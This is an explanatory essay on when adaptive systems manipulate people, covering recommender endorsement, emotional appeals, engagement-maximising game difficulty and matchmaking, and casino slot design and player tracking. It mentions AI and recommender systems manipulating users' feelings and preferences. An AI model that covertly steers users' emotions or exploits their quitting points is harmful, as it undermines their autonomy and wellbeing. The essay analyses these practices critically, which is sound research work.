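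Researchers could measure covertness by asking people whether they noticed the influence, but people may be wrong, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. This standard is stricter than requiring a notice in the terms of service, and even the designers of a complex recommender might not meet it.

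Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which raises the same baseline problem as the feed example. Without the recommender, users might see random items, the newest items first, a competitor's product or no product at all. Designers could instead specify a "delicate state", meaning the parts of a person, such as beliefs or moods, that the system should have no incentive to change. A loop built to steer feelings can't protect mood because mood is its target, but it could still protect what the user believes and wants. Some researchers avoid judgements about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn would also count as manipulation.

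### Would the user approve?

People sometimes ask to be influenced, as when pupils ask for help with maths, which suggests letting them judge whether the influence is manipulative. A person endorses an influence if they approve of it once they understand it and have had time to reflect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar idea to describe rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments and leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs.

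*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* applies this to changes in taste. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would change his preferences in a direction he wants. People also care how their preferences change. They usually welcome a change that comes from their own learning or experience, but may reject the same change if an outsider engineered it without permission. The paper suggests that a recommender should predict how an item will change someone's preferences and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its platform next month, and ask after a change whether they approve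 of it.

The difficulty is that a successful manipulator produces endorsement too. Bob approves of the conspiracy content once it has converted him. The meta-preferences paper concedes that a recommender could change what users want to want, and then change their preferences with their permission, though it says nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than preferences, so they should help protect someone during one bad evening with a feed, but they may offer less protection against a system that person uses every day for years.

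Asking people before the change whether they endorse it avoids approval that the system itself has produced. But the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet, shows that people can be wrong beforehand about what the change will be like. Asking afterwards, with a full explanation of how the influence worked, would expose approval that depended on ignorance, but not approval that the system produced in someone who understands the method and is grateful. Disapproval doesn't prove manipulation either, since a patient may resent an honest diagnosis. Endorsement is most convincing when people who know the method give it both before the change and afterwards, once they have spent some time away from the system. The company running the system is poorly placed to ask, because it has an interest in the answers.

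### When the feeling fits the facts

Most of these criteria apply to any influence, but emotional influence is also suspected of being manipulative simply because it works through feelings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, gives emotional framing as an example of how manipulation can bypass careful thought by swaying people with something other than the merits of an argument.

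But emotions can respond to the merits. Fear fits a real danger and grief fits a real loss, and someone who feels neither is not reasoning better. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* describes theories on which emotions are part of deliberation. One holds that emotions make people's values more noticeable to them when they have to choose. A stronger one holds that the feeling is the moral judgement, and the reasons come afterwards as justification. If either theory is right, an appeal to emotion doesn't have to bypass deliberation, but whoever controls the emotion has some control over the deliberation. Farina points out that reading people's emotions before and after an attempt to influence them lets the influencer check whether it worked, which a closed loop does on every turn. She also allows for good uses, such as software that warns people when an emotion is likely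 to lead them into dangerous behaviour.

On an argument built from Noggle's account, an emotional appeal manipulates only when the emotion doesn't fit the situation, either because it is the wrong emotion or because it is too strong or too weak. An emotion directs attention and makes some facts stand out. If it fits, those facts are real and important, so the appeal helps the person respond to them, whereas manipulation makes people respond worse. In one of Noggle's examples, Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. Sadness would fit, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her, which is manipulation.

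Another of Noggle's examples shows that the feeling has to be relevant to the decision as well as fit the facts. Jill's employer may be about to lay people off. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her about her job so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her anxiety fits the threat to her job, but it has no bearing on which family they should visit.

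Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a harder case. A politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents because he expects their angry protests to win him votes. Their anger fits the remarks and is relevant to whether they should protest, but Klenk thinks the politician still manipulates them. One could reply that he outmanoeuvred them without interfering with their judgement, so the case is not clear enough to refute the argument alone. It resembles a feed of true and infuriating news, chosen because anger keeps people reading. Each reaction may fit its story, but a hundred true stories about crime can still leave a reader more afraid than the crime rate justifies, so one has to check whether the overall mood fits as well as each reaction.

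A closed-loop system can't make this check from its sensor data alone. Heart rate doesn't show what a feeling is about, and a mood like restlessness may not be about anything. A music player with a target for pleasantness would work against a bereaved listener's grief just as it would against boredom. The same playlist can calm airline passengers during ordinary turbulence, when calm is appropriate, and during an emergency in which they need to act, when it isn't. Someone has to set the standard for which emotions are appropriate, and Noggle doubts that an objective one exists, which is partly why he relies on the influencer's own standard.

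### Questions to put to a system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence, which makes manipulative outputs hard to monitor. Training models to support users' autonomy or wellbeing is also difficult, because what users want in the moment may differ from what they say they want on reflection.

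The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever define manipulation, because cases only resemble the clearest examples more or less closely. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need a definition. They can pick out the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. The definitions above supply nine such features. A yes to any of these questions is a reason for suspicion, but no single yes proves manipulation:

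1. Incentive: does the system score higher if it changes how users feel or what they want?
2. Intent: would the system behave differently if its actions didn't have that effect on users?
3. Covertness: are users unaware that the system is influencing them, how it does so, or to what end?
4. Reasoning: does the influence get round, wear down or distort users' ability to weigh the choice?
5. Fit: does the system produce feelings that don't fit the facts or have no bearing on the decision, even by its designers' own standards?
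6. Carelessness: did the designers or the training process select the method because it works, regardless of whether it shows users any reasons?
7. Vulnerability: does the influence depend on a weakness, such as loneliness or tiredness, or create one?
8. Harm: does the system leave users worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative?
9. Endorsement: would users object to the change, or to the method, if they understood both and had time to reflect away from the system?

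## Do games that adapt to the player's feelings serve the player?

People buy horror games to be frightened, so a game that frightens them on purpose gives them what they paid for. Because players have already agreed to some steering of their feelings, games are a useful place to try out the nine questions. Game companies have also published how several of their closed loops work, in some cases with the formulas and the results of live tests.

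### Pacing fear in Left 4 Dead

In *Left 4 Dead*, four players fight their way through zombies together, and a program called the AI Director decides when and where the zombies appear. Booth's 2009 slides, *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, explain how the Director estimates each player's "emotional intensity" and adjusts the threats in response.

The estimate is one number per player. It rises when zombies injure the player (more for a worse injury), when the player is too badly hurt to go on, when a zombie pulls or pushes the player off a ledge, and when a zombie dies nearby (more if it is closer). It falls toward zero over time, except while zombies are attacking that player. The Director takes the highest of the four players' numbers and uses it to move through four phases:

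1. Build up: the Director sends the full range of threats until the number crosses a threshold.
2. Sustain peak: it keeps them coming for another 3 to 5 seconds.
3. Peak fade: it cuts threats to a minimum and waits for the number to drop out of the peak range, so that players can finish the fight they are in.
4. Relax: it keeps threats at a minimum for 30 to 45 seconds, or until the players have moved far enough toward the next safe room. Then it starts building up again.

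During the lull, no new crowds of zombies arrive, though special zombies already present may still attack. Bosses, the most powerful zombies, appear regardless of the cycle because leaving them out affected the overall pacing too much.

Emotional intensity here is a guess based on events in the game. A bored player on a twentieth run gets the same number as a terrified beginner who has taken the same damage. Because the Director responds to the highest number among the four players, one player in trouble triggers a rest for all of them, whether or not the other three want one.

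The Director's rules let intensity rise to a limit and then bring it down, because Booth considers constant combat tiring and long quiet periods boring. Booth describes the aim as maximising "drama", but the rules don't maximise anything. So the Director is closer to the heart-rate player on the plane than to a feed that maximises the time people spend on it, except that the Director's target moves up and down.

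Booth also lists replayability as a goal, because returning players make the game's online community grow, which brings further sales. But the Director gets no signal when someone returns or buys anything, so it can't learn to frighten people in whatever way sells best. By the test of intent described earlier, it doesn't intend to frighten them either. It tracks only damage and kills, so it would go on sending zombies as before even if they stopped frightening anyone. Any intention to frighten belongs to the designers, who could explain it to players without embarrassment. The company profits when people enjoy being frightened, but that is objectionable only if the profit depends on something players would reject if they understood it.

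### Difficulty chosen to keep people playing

Dynamic difficulty adjustment automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to how the player is doing or feeling. Most such systems try to predict and prevent boredom or frustration. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) that instead aims to maximise the number of rounds a person plays over the whole game.

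The system applies to games with levels, where a player has to win one level to reach the next. After each round, a player can win and move up, lose and try again, or stop playing. Xue and colleagues call it churn when someone doesn't play for seven days, and they estimate the risk from the records of earlier players who were on the same level and the same try. Let *w* be the chance of winning the round, *a* the churn rate after a win, and *b* the churn rate after a loss. The number of rounds the system expects from someone on try *t* at level *k* is then:

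R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a) × R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b) × R(k, t+1)

The 1 counts the round in progress. The second term covers players who win and stay to play the next level, and the last covers players who lose and stay to try again. The software works backwards from the end of the game, where no rounds remain, so it has already calculated both later values when it reaches an earlier state.

The system then chooses the win rate, *w*, within the limits that the level allows. The formula is linear in *w*, so the best choice is at one end of the range unless the two ends tie. If (1 − a) × R(k+1, 1) is larger than (1 − b) × R(k, t+1), the system picks the highest win rate, and if it is smaller, the lowest. The formula gives no advantage to a middle setting where the challenge matches the player's skill, which many earlier systems aimed for.

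Suppose that a win leads to 40 more rounds and a loss to 42. A loss can lead to more rounds because the player has to repeat the level and still has all the later ones to come. The choice then depends on how many people quit after losing:

| Churn after a win | Churn after a loss | Value of a win | Value of a loss | Win rate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.95 × 40 = 38.0 | 0.97 × 42 = 40.74 | Lowest |
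| 5% | 12% | 0.95 × 40 = 38.0 | 0.88 × 42 = 36.96 | Highest |

The system changes what it does when about 9.5% of players who lose at a given point in the game quit. Where fewer quit, it gives players harder boards, so their persistence makes them more likely to lose. Where more quit, it gives players easier boards, which make them more likely to win. In the terms of the nine questions, the system has an incentive to influence players, and it meets the test for intent, because changing only how people react to a loss reverses its choice.

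These numbers are invented, and Xue and colleagues don't report how often their software made the game harder. They mention that it kept recommending an easier setting for some levels, which was a signal to designers to make those levels easier for everyone. The system also uses average churn rates and has very little information about any individual, so it treats a player who is laughing about a tenth defeat the same as one who is furious about it.

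Xue and colleagues tested the system on the public in a mobile game where players swap coloured items to line up three of a kind. Each round starts from one of 100 board layouts. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest layout and 15% with the hardest, so the software could change the difficulty by choosing the layout. One group of players got random layouts, as before, and the other got layouts chosen by the software. By the time of the paper, the test had run for about six months, and EA had raised the share of players getting chosen layouts from 10% to 40% and then to 70%.

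Players whose layouts the software chose played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds, depending on the phase and the type of phone, and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more minutes in the game. Revenue did not differ significantly. The researchers think this is probably because people who are about to leave seldom spend much money.

This is good evidence that choosing the layout makes people play more. It doesn't show that they enjoyed the game more, because Xue and colleagues report only rounds, minutes and revenue. It also doesn't show that players' tastes changed, since they may have played more because the game suited the tastes they already had. If players had kept playing more after EA switched the system off, that would be some evidence of a lasting change in taste, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

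### Opponents chosen to keep people playing

In a game against other people, the difficulty depends on the opponent, so a company can adjust it by deciding who plays whom. Matchmaking systems usually pair people of similar skill, on the assumption that players want fair matches. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed instead pairing people to keep as many of them playing as possible.

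The study started from records of a popular EA game, which showed that a player's risk of quitting for a week varied with their last three results. Among players who had lost twice and then won, 2.6 to 2.7% stopped. The figure was 3.7% after three wins, 4.9% after two wins and a loss, and 5.1% after three losses.

The software considers every possible pair of waiting players. It uses their skill ratings to estimate how likely each result is, and their recent matches to estimate how likely each player would be to stop playing after that result. It adds the two players' risks of stopping. A standard algorithm then pairs everybody so that the total across all pairs is as low as possible.

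If Ana, who has just lost twice, beats Ben, who has just won twice, her risk of churn is 2.7% and his is 4.9%, a total of 7.6%. If Ben wins, the total is 8.8%. The software can therefore lower the total by pairing people like Ana with people on winning streaks whom they can probably beat. This makes Ben slightly more likely to leave and Ana much less likely to, but the software is minimizing only the total. A single-player game steers someone's feelings with a layout or a crowd of zombies, whereas this system uses another customer who also came to enjoy the game.

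Chen and colleagues also worked out when fair matches are best under their objective. If whether players quit depends only on their next result, pairing equals is optimal when a win and a loss together drive away more people than two draws do. If the draws drive away more people, pairing equals is the worst possible policy. The calculation gives no value to fairness itself. It also assumes that evenly matched players draw more often, but in the game they studied, about 20% of matches were draws whatever the gap in skill.

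They tested the method only in simulation. They used records of 36.9 million matches to build models of skill and of churn, which they defined as not playing again within eight hours. Then they ran 10,000 rounds of matchmaking for each of several methods and pool sizes. In pools of 200 to 500 players, their method kept about 0.7% more players than skill matching did. In pools of 100, it kept slightly fewer. They calculate that a 0.7% advantage would grow to 15% over twenty matches if it recurred in each.

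The simulation used the same churn model to guide the matchmaker and to decide which simulated players left. The results therefore show that the algorithm can exploit the model, but real players might react differently, for example if they notice that easy wins tend to follow bad runs.

### The purchase-driving patent

Chen and colleagues point out that a company could give the matchmaker other objectives, such as time in the game "or even spending". Activision, which publishes the shooting series *Call of Duty*, had already applied for a patent on matchmaking that encourages purchases. *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) quotes two examples from the patent. In one, the system matches a beginner with an expert so that the beginner will want to buy the expert's weapons. In the other, it places a player who has just bought a weapon in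 a match where that weapon is unusually effective, "giving the player an impression that the particular weapon was a good purchase".

Showing a beginner what an expert uses is close to ordinary advertising, except that it doesn't look like an advert. The example of the new weapon is worse, because the player takes one match as evidence of what the weapon is generally like, when the system picked that match because it is unrepresentative. On Noggle's account this is clearly manipulation, since the system's designers would be trying to give the player a belief they know to be unreliable. The player's satisfaction with the purchase wouldn't fit the facts either.

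Activision told Gwaltney that a research team independent of its game studios had filed the patent in 2015 as an exploratory project, and that no game had used it. The patent shows that people at a large publisher thought of this design and considered it worth protecting, but it isn't evidence that the company manipulated anyone this way.

### Activision's tests on players

Seven years later, Activision published *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), a much fuller account of the system it does use. The factors it lists include connection quality, waiting time, skill, and whether players use voice chat, but not purchases. Good connections and short waits take priority over skill.

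In early 2024, Activision loosened skill matching for half of its North American players in *Modern Warfare III* and kept the usual rules for the other half. After a month, it divided players into ten equal groups by skill. Fewer players came back within two weeks than under the usual rules in every group except the most skilled, where more did. Players in 80% of the population also became more likely to quit mid-match, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone. Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) notes that the company didn't tell players about the experiment.

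Activision has also tested stricter skill matching. With it, 90% of players quit fewer matches, but highly skilled players had a worse time, and the company decided not to adopt the change. A system designed only to minimise quitting would presumably have kept the stricter matching. Activision says it was aiming for a balance between groups of players.

Activision admits that it has no direct measure of fun. It relies on return rates, quitting, match results and player surveys, and it has found that people who quit more report less fun. Its proxies are therefore better supported than EA's use of rounds played. But the link between quitting and fun might not hold if the company optimised for low quitting, since people also stay in matches to avoid a penalty or finish an unlock. Activision also had a motive to publish these results, because some players had been complaining about skill matching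 for years. The paper shows most of its effects as bar charts for each skill group. Activision concedes that the fall in returning players may look small, but argues that the losses would compound as the weakest players left and others took their place at the bottom.

Even so, this is the best evidence in this area that a hidden adjustment helped most of the people subject to it. Under looser matching, the weakest 20 to 30% of players scored fewer kills a minute, while the strongest tenth scored more. If skill matching is steering, it mostly helps players who would otherwise lose badly and disadvantages those who would otherwise beat them.

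### When people play longer

In EA's system and Activision's tests, longer play counts as a good sign. A trial of the game *Nightingale* shows that it can be hard to tell what longer play means. In *Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale*, Yu, Guzdial and colleagues built an AI director that learned which kinds of task each player liked. Players chose tasks from a job board, which offered three building, crafting, killing or gathering tasks at a time. The director tracked which tasks each player accepted and offered more of that type. A comparison group got random tasks.

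Friends and relatives of the developers played an early version over one weekend in 2021 without knowing about the comparison. The researchers had usable data from 208 player profiles, 75 with the director and 133 with random tasks. The median player spent 117 minutes in the game with the director and 171 minutes without it, a statistically significant difference. But the rate at which players accepted tasks, which the director was designed to raise, didn't differ significantly.

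Yu and colleagues suggest that random tasks may have kept people playing longer because the reward was intermittent: a player who only sometimes finds an appealing task has a reason to check the board again. They treat the longer play as a possible sign of a better experience, but it could equally mean that the director's players found what they wanted sooner and felt free to stop. If so, a studio that judged the two versions by play time would drop the one that served players better.

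The trial's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers call the trial inconclusive. The exit survey had only sixteen respondents whose group was known. Some tasks were unfinished or much easier than others, so players may have had no stable preferences for the director to learn. Players could also team up with the studio's developers, which may have kept some playing for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

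For *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, Mi and Gao (2025) built seven small games of different genres, and 100 people played three versions of each over six weeks. One version never adjusted its difficulty. Another changed the general skill of the computer-controlled characters. The full version changed particular settings, such as how often an enemy's blows landed. Both adaptive versions tracked how long people played in each interval. If play time kept falling within one challenge, the software made that challenge easier, on the assumption that it was too hard. If play time kept falling from one challenge to the next, the software made the game harder, on the assumption that the player was bored.

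People played the full version longest and also gave it the highest scores on an engagement questionnaire. But the questionnaire measures immersion, presence, flow and absorption, and a person can be absorbed in a game and regret it later. Asking players whether they were glad to have spent the time would have come closer to measuring endorsement.

Body sensors mostly track arousal. A game that used them could pace excitement more precisely than the Director, which relies on damage and kills, but it would still need another way to find out whether the player welcomed the excitement.

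### Agreeing to hidden adjustments

Xue and colleagues adjusted difficulty through the board layout partly because players can't see the change. They write that players should not "feel coddled or abused", and that visible help would spoil the sense of accomplishment even for players who won. Mi and Gao likewise advise designers against changing a player's own fixed attributes, because players would notice. Both systems are therefore covert by design, which counts against them.

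Still, the designers' reason for hiding adjustments has some merit. Someone who asks a stronger friend for a good game of chess may want the friend to hold back a little without mentioning it, because being told at each move would ruin the game. A player may want the same from software, in which case hiding the individual adjustments respects that wish.

*Left 4 Dead* hides only the timing of its attacks from players. Booth argues that players lose suspense when they can memorise where the zombies are, so the Director sends crowds at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds on normal difficulty. A player could read all of Booth's slides and still jump when the next crowd arrived, so the enjoyment doesn't depend on a mistake about how the game works.

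A player of EA's game who has heard nothing about the system will probably assume that the layouts are random and take a win as a sign of improvement. Learning about the easy layouts could spoil wins from months ago. It could also affect whether the player continues, because "I'm getting better at this" is a reason to keep playing. With the purchase-driving patent, a buyer who learns that the system picked a match to make the new rifle look good no longer has that match as a reason to buy another. Disclosure would change almost nothing for players of the zombie game and would take some pride from players of the puzzle game, but it would defeat the whole purpose of the patent's design.

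Consent to the *kind* of adjustment can therefore justify hiding each instance, but only if it covers the objective as well as the method. At the start of the puzzle game, EA could tell players, "We may give you an easier board when you are stuck." Or it could tell them, "We choose easier or harder boards, whichever we expect will make you play more rounds." Both notices could describe the same software, but the first leaves out the goal of making people play more, which is the part they are most likely to mind. Similarly, the chess player who wanted a friend to hold back might object on learning that the friend had been winning and losing on purpose to keep the game going until midnight.

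The published tests don't show how much such a notice would reduce enjoyment. Xue and colleagues compared chosen layouts with random ones, and Mi and Gao compared adaptive games with fixed ones. Neither compared a hidden system with one that players knew about in advance. If players who had read an honest notice enjoyed the game just as much, that would remove the case for hiding the practice itself, though not the case for hiding each adjustment.

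Consent also means little if players can't refuse. Refusing would be easy in the puzzle game, since EA could give random layouts to anyone who asked for them. It is harder when players share a pool of opponents, because one person's choice changes other people's matches. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) gives this as the reason the company had not offered a playlist that ignored skill. The company's tests suggested that players of low and average skill would avoid it, leaving the experts to play each other.

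The company later changed course. PC Gamer's *Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill-based matchmaking* reports that the studio Treyarch chose to give skill minimal weight by default in its next game. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) reports that most playlists at launch were labelled "Open", meaning that skill counted for little, and one was labelled "Standard", meaning that it counted for a lot. *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that the developers announced a further reduction in July 2026.

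These labels show one way players can consent to a kind of adjustment. Players know roughly how the system will choose their opponents, though not how it put together any particular match, and they can pick the other list. But the labels describe only how much skill counts, not which number the company watches when it decides to change the rules.

The change of course also complicates the idea of letting users judge. Activision's own tests had found that looser matching drove away players in nine groups out of ten, yet its critics had asked for it. Perhaps the loudest critics were experts, who stood to gain from looser matching, or perhaps many ordinary players preferred varied matches on reflection, even though they quit more of them. Neither return rates nor complaints can show which explanation is right. Highton (2026) reports in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking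 Playlist* that the game launched in October 2026 without an open playlist. That week, Kotzer (2026) reported in *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream* that its multiplayer director, Joe Cecot, doubts any matchmaking system could satisfy everyone.

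## What do gambling machines and player tracking show about exploitation?

A puzzle game that keeps someone playing takes up their time. Extra play on a slot machine usually costs them money too, because the machine pays back less than people bet. The designers of an ordinary slot machine fix its odds, lights and sounds in advance, and chance decides each spin, so the machine doesn't respond to the player's feelings. The closed loops are outside the machine, where companies choose which designs to keep and casinos track their customers.

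### Losses disguised as wins

Older slot machines take a bet on one line of symbols, so a player who bets one cent and gets two cents back has won. Newer machines take bets on many lines at once. A player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets two cents back has lost 18 cents, but the machine still plays the music and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, compared a 20-line game with a one-line game. Both cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of the money bet, so 250 spins cost a player about $3.80 on either. The results of those spins were very different:

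| Result | 20-line game | One-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss, in silence | 168 | 237 |
| Loss disguised as a win | 49 | 0 |
| Real win | 33 | 13 |

The 20-line game played a celebration after 82 spins, 49 of which were losses. Its payouts could be more frequent because its real wins were smaller, averaging $1.23 compared with $3.55.

Dixon and colleagues have tested in several ways whether players react to disguised losses as losses. In one experiment, novices played a commercial machine while sensors recorded their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. It rose about as much after a disguised loss as after a real win, and more than after a full loss. Another experiment measured how long players paused before the next spin, since players usually pause longer after bigger wins. They paused about as long after getting two cents back on a 20-cent bet as after getting two cents back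 on a one-cent bet.

Novices might not have learned to read the machine, so for the 2017 study the researchers recruited people at a casino in Brantford, Ontario, who played at least once a month. They hid a sensor under the spin button of a realistic simulator, because players tend to press harder after an exciting result. The 136 players in the analysis pressed harder after disguised losses than after full losses, and about as hard as after small wins. Experience had evidently not taught them to react to disguised losses as losses.

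Players do miscount their wins, though a bodily reaction alone doesn't prove it. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), students played 200 spins that included 27 real wins. Those who began with the standard sounds later estimated that they had won about 50 times. The researchers suggest that people use sound as a shortcut because working out the result across 20 lines is hard, and that a jingle seems to mean a win because full losses are silent.

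If so, changing the sound should change the reaction. Scarfe and colleagues had 73 students play one session with the standard sounds and one in which every loss, disguised or not, produced an unpleasant noise. They compared the pause after a disguised loss with the pauses after full losses and small wins. In the students' first session, the unpleasant noise brought the pause after disguised losses closer to the pause after full losses and further from the pause after small wins. In a second experiment, with 70 students, only disguised losses made the noise. In the first session, the pause after disguised losses again moved further from the pause after small wins, but it did not move closer to the pause after full losses.

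The sounds' effect on how often players believed they had won depended on the order of the sessions. In the first experiment, students who switched from standard to unpleasant sounds estimated about 50 wins in the first session and 38 in the second. Students who started with the unpleasant sounds estimated 46 and then 44, so hearing them from the start did not correct their estimates.

Enjoyment also depended on the order of play. It fell sharply when students moved from the standard machine to the one with unpleasant noises, but students who played the noisy machine first rated it about as enjoyable as other students rated the standard machine. Scarfe and colleagues worry that operators will reject the sounds because they make play less pleasant. The first-session ratings suggest that the loss of enjoyment may come mostly from the contrast with the standard machine.

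Disguised losses also seem to prolong play, though probably not for everyone. Scarfe and colleagues describe an experiment in which gamblers played 100 spins and could then continue as long as they liked. Those at high risk of gambling problems continued longer with a moderate number of disguised losses than with few or many. Perhaps players notice that the celebrations are misleading when there are too many. There is also some evidence from real machines. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* (Graydon, Stange and Dixon, 2018) cites an analysis of machine records in which players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after a full one.

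Graydon and colleagues' own experiment let 33 students choose among four games. Two paid back 115% of the money bet and two paid back 85%, and one game in each pair had disguised losses. When asked which game they wanted to continue with, 58% chose the winning game with disguised losses and 24% chose the winning game without them. On the losing games, disguised losses made no significant difference, and students rated the game with them somewhat lower. Every casino machine is a losing game over time, so the experiment is weak evidence that disguised losses draw people to casino machines.

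### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. Manufacturers can weight the reels to stop often next to a jackpot symbol, which produces more near misses than chance would. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again and costs the machine's owner nothing.

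*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 41 studies of near misses. Ten of the 11 that measured skin conductance found large responses. Nine found that near misses affected people's motivation to play or how long they persisted. Yet people often rated near misses as less pleasant than wins, and in several studies as less pleasant than ordinary losses. Wanting to play again after an unpleasant result resembles the split between "wanting" and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, but it could also be ordinary frustration.

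Other findings fit Skinner's idea less well. In two studies, players couldn't tell apart machines with different rates of near misses. In another, near misses didn't affect people's expectation of winning. Narrowly missing a big win on a wheel of fortune made people feel luckier in one study and less lucky in another.

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, tested whether near misses prolong play. They trained pigeons, and in a second experiment people, on simplified slot machines and then stopped the payouts. If near misses act as rewards, they should delay giving up, but they did not in either experiment. A near miss can therefore excite people and make them say they want to continue without necessarily making them play more. Barton and colleagues consider Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near misses justified, but the evidence that near misses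 affect feelings is stronger than the evidence that they affect behaviour.

### The zone and dark flow

These findings come mostly from laboratories and simulators, where researchers control the results and people play for small sums that the researchers provide. The best-known account of what long sessions feel like is the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's ethnography of machine gambling in Las Vegas. Players told her about a state they called the zone, in which they are so absorbed in the machine that nothing else matters. Researchers can learn from interviews like hers what committed players get from the machine, which a student playing 200 spins may never experience. But they can't tell from interviews alone how common the state is, or which features of the machine cause it.

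Dixon and colleagues measured a similar state at the Brantford casino and called it dark flow, after "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for deep absorption in an activity, usually a worthwhile one. Players rated statements such as "I forgot everything around me" and "I lost track of time". Those with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow, with a correlation of 0.57 on the 20-line game and 0.49 on the one-line game, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The difference between the two games was small but statistically significant. Players with more symptoms of depression also reported more dark flow (a correlation of 0.51).

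The researchers suggest that some depressed people gamble for relief. A machine that requires a response every few seconds, and rewards some of those responses, gives players little time to brood. Some problem gamblers have told the researchers that playing is the only time they aren't thinking about the sadness in their lives. Players who became more absorbed were also more likely to expect gambling to lift their mood and reduce tension. But the researchers measured everything on one occasion, so the study can't show whether depression leads people to seek absorption or gambling losses make them depressed. Money trouble or loneliness could contribute to both.

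In the same data, the severity of players' gambling problems was strongly related to how absorbed they were but almost unrelated to how much they enjoyed the game, with a correlation of 0.09 for enjoyment on the 20-line game. A measure of engagement that counts absorption as a success can therefore rate a game highly for absorbing problem gamblers, even if they enjoy it no more than other players do. The questionnaire that Mi and Gao used to show that adaptive games were engaging counted absorption in this way.

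### Finding the point at which someone quits

A slot machine can affect players in these ways without any data about them. Casinos collect data on individuals through loyalty cards, which players insert in the machine to earn points. Schüll reports in *The Touch-point Collective* that nearly 70% of American casino customers took part in such programmes. The systems recorded every bet, win and loss, how fast the customer pressed the buttons, and what meals and drinks they bought. One company, Harrah's, divided its customers into ninety segments, each with its own marketing.

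At a trade fair in 2007, a software representative showed Schüll a map of one casino floor that used colour to show how long women had played at each machine. Every evening, women under thirty left one side of a popular row and men over fifty took their places. The men were coming out of a nearby show and bothering the women, so managers created a separate area with the machines the women liked and advertised it to them by post. Profits soon exceeded their earlier level. This is the most favourable case for tracking in Schüll's account, because the casino made more money by solving a problem its customers had.

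Schüll described a much less favourable use of player tracking to the philosopher Evan Selinger in *Inside the casino, the house is always watching*. Casinos use a customer's history to estimate their "pain points", the events in a game that typically make them stop. At one casino company, a manager in a back room could see that a customer was approaching such a point and send over a "luck ambassador", an employee with a gift such as a bonus certificate. This is a closed loop in which the card records the customer's play, the software estimates when they will leave, and the gift is the action, whose effect shows up in the next few minutes of play.

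Customers disliked the interruption and didn't want to go to a kiosk to claim the bonus. Giving it inside the game would avoid both problems, but the law forbade changing a game's odds during a session. Schüll says engineers were developing patents to get around this. The machine would pay out at the lowest rate the law allowed while putting a further percentage of each bet into a "bonus pot". When the software detected that the player was close to quitting, it would pay out some of the pot. The legal argument was that the pot belonged to a separate "marketing module" and left the game's odds unchanged. Schüll calls this technically disingenuous, since the player sees only one stream of winnings and has paid for the bonus without knowing it.

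Schüll's account is evidence that people in the industry built the first system and wanted the second. Schüll doesn't say how many casinos used either, or how much longer customers stayed. Other sources do show that the commercial aim is real. The Wall Street Journal (2000) reported that Harrah's scored gamblers by how profitable they could be and produced "behavior modification reports". According to these reports, one slot player would respond best to cash and another to a free hotel room.

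*Player Budget*, a page by the casino systems maker Acres Manufacturing, explains how to find customers worth more effort. Its example is a player who loses her first $100, keeps adding money until she has put in $800, then wins most of it back and leaves only $100 down. A casino that looked only at her final loss would underrate her. The company advises giving her priority over a player who has shown a willingness to put in only an eighth as much, and points out that she still has $700 in hand. Someone worried about gambling problems might read the same record as a sign that she was chasing losses, or betting more to win back what she had lost.

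### Using the same data to protect players

Casinos can use similar information to get people to stop, and Harrah's also had "ambassadors" for this purpose. *When casinos decide you're losing too much money* describes a customer who had told a casino employee about refinancing his house and gambling with his retirement money. On his next visit, a manager was to express concern, give him a helpline number and offer to stop the casino's mailings to his home. The information came from a conversation rather than a card, but software can also look for warning signs.

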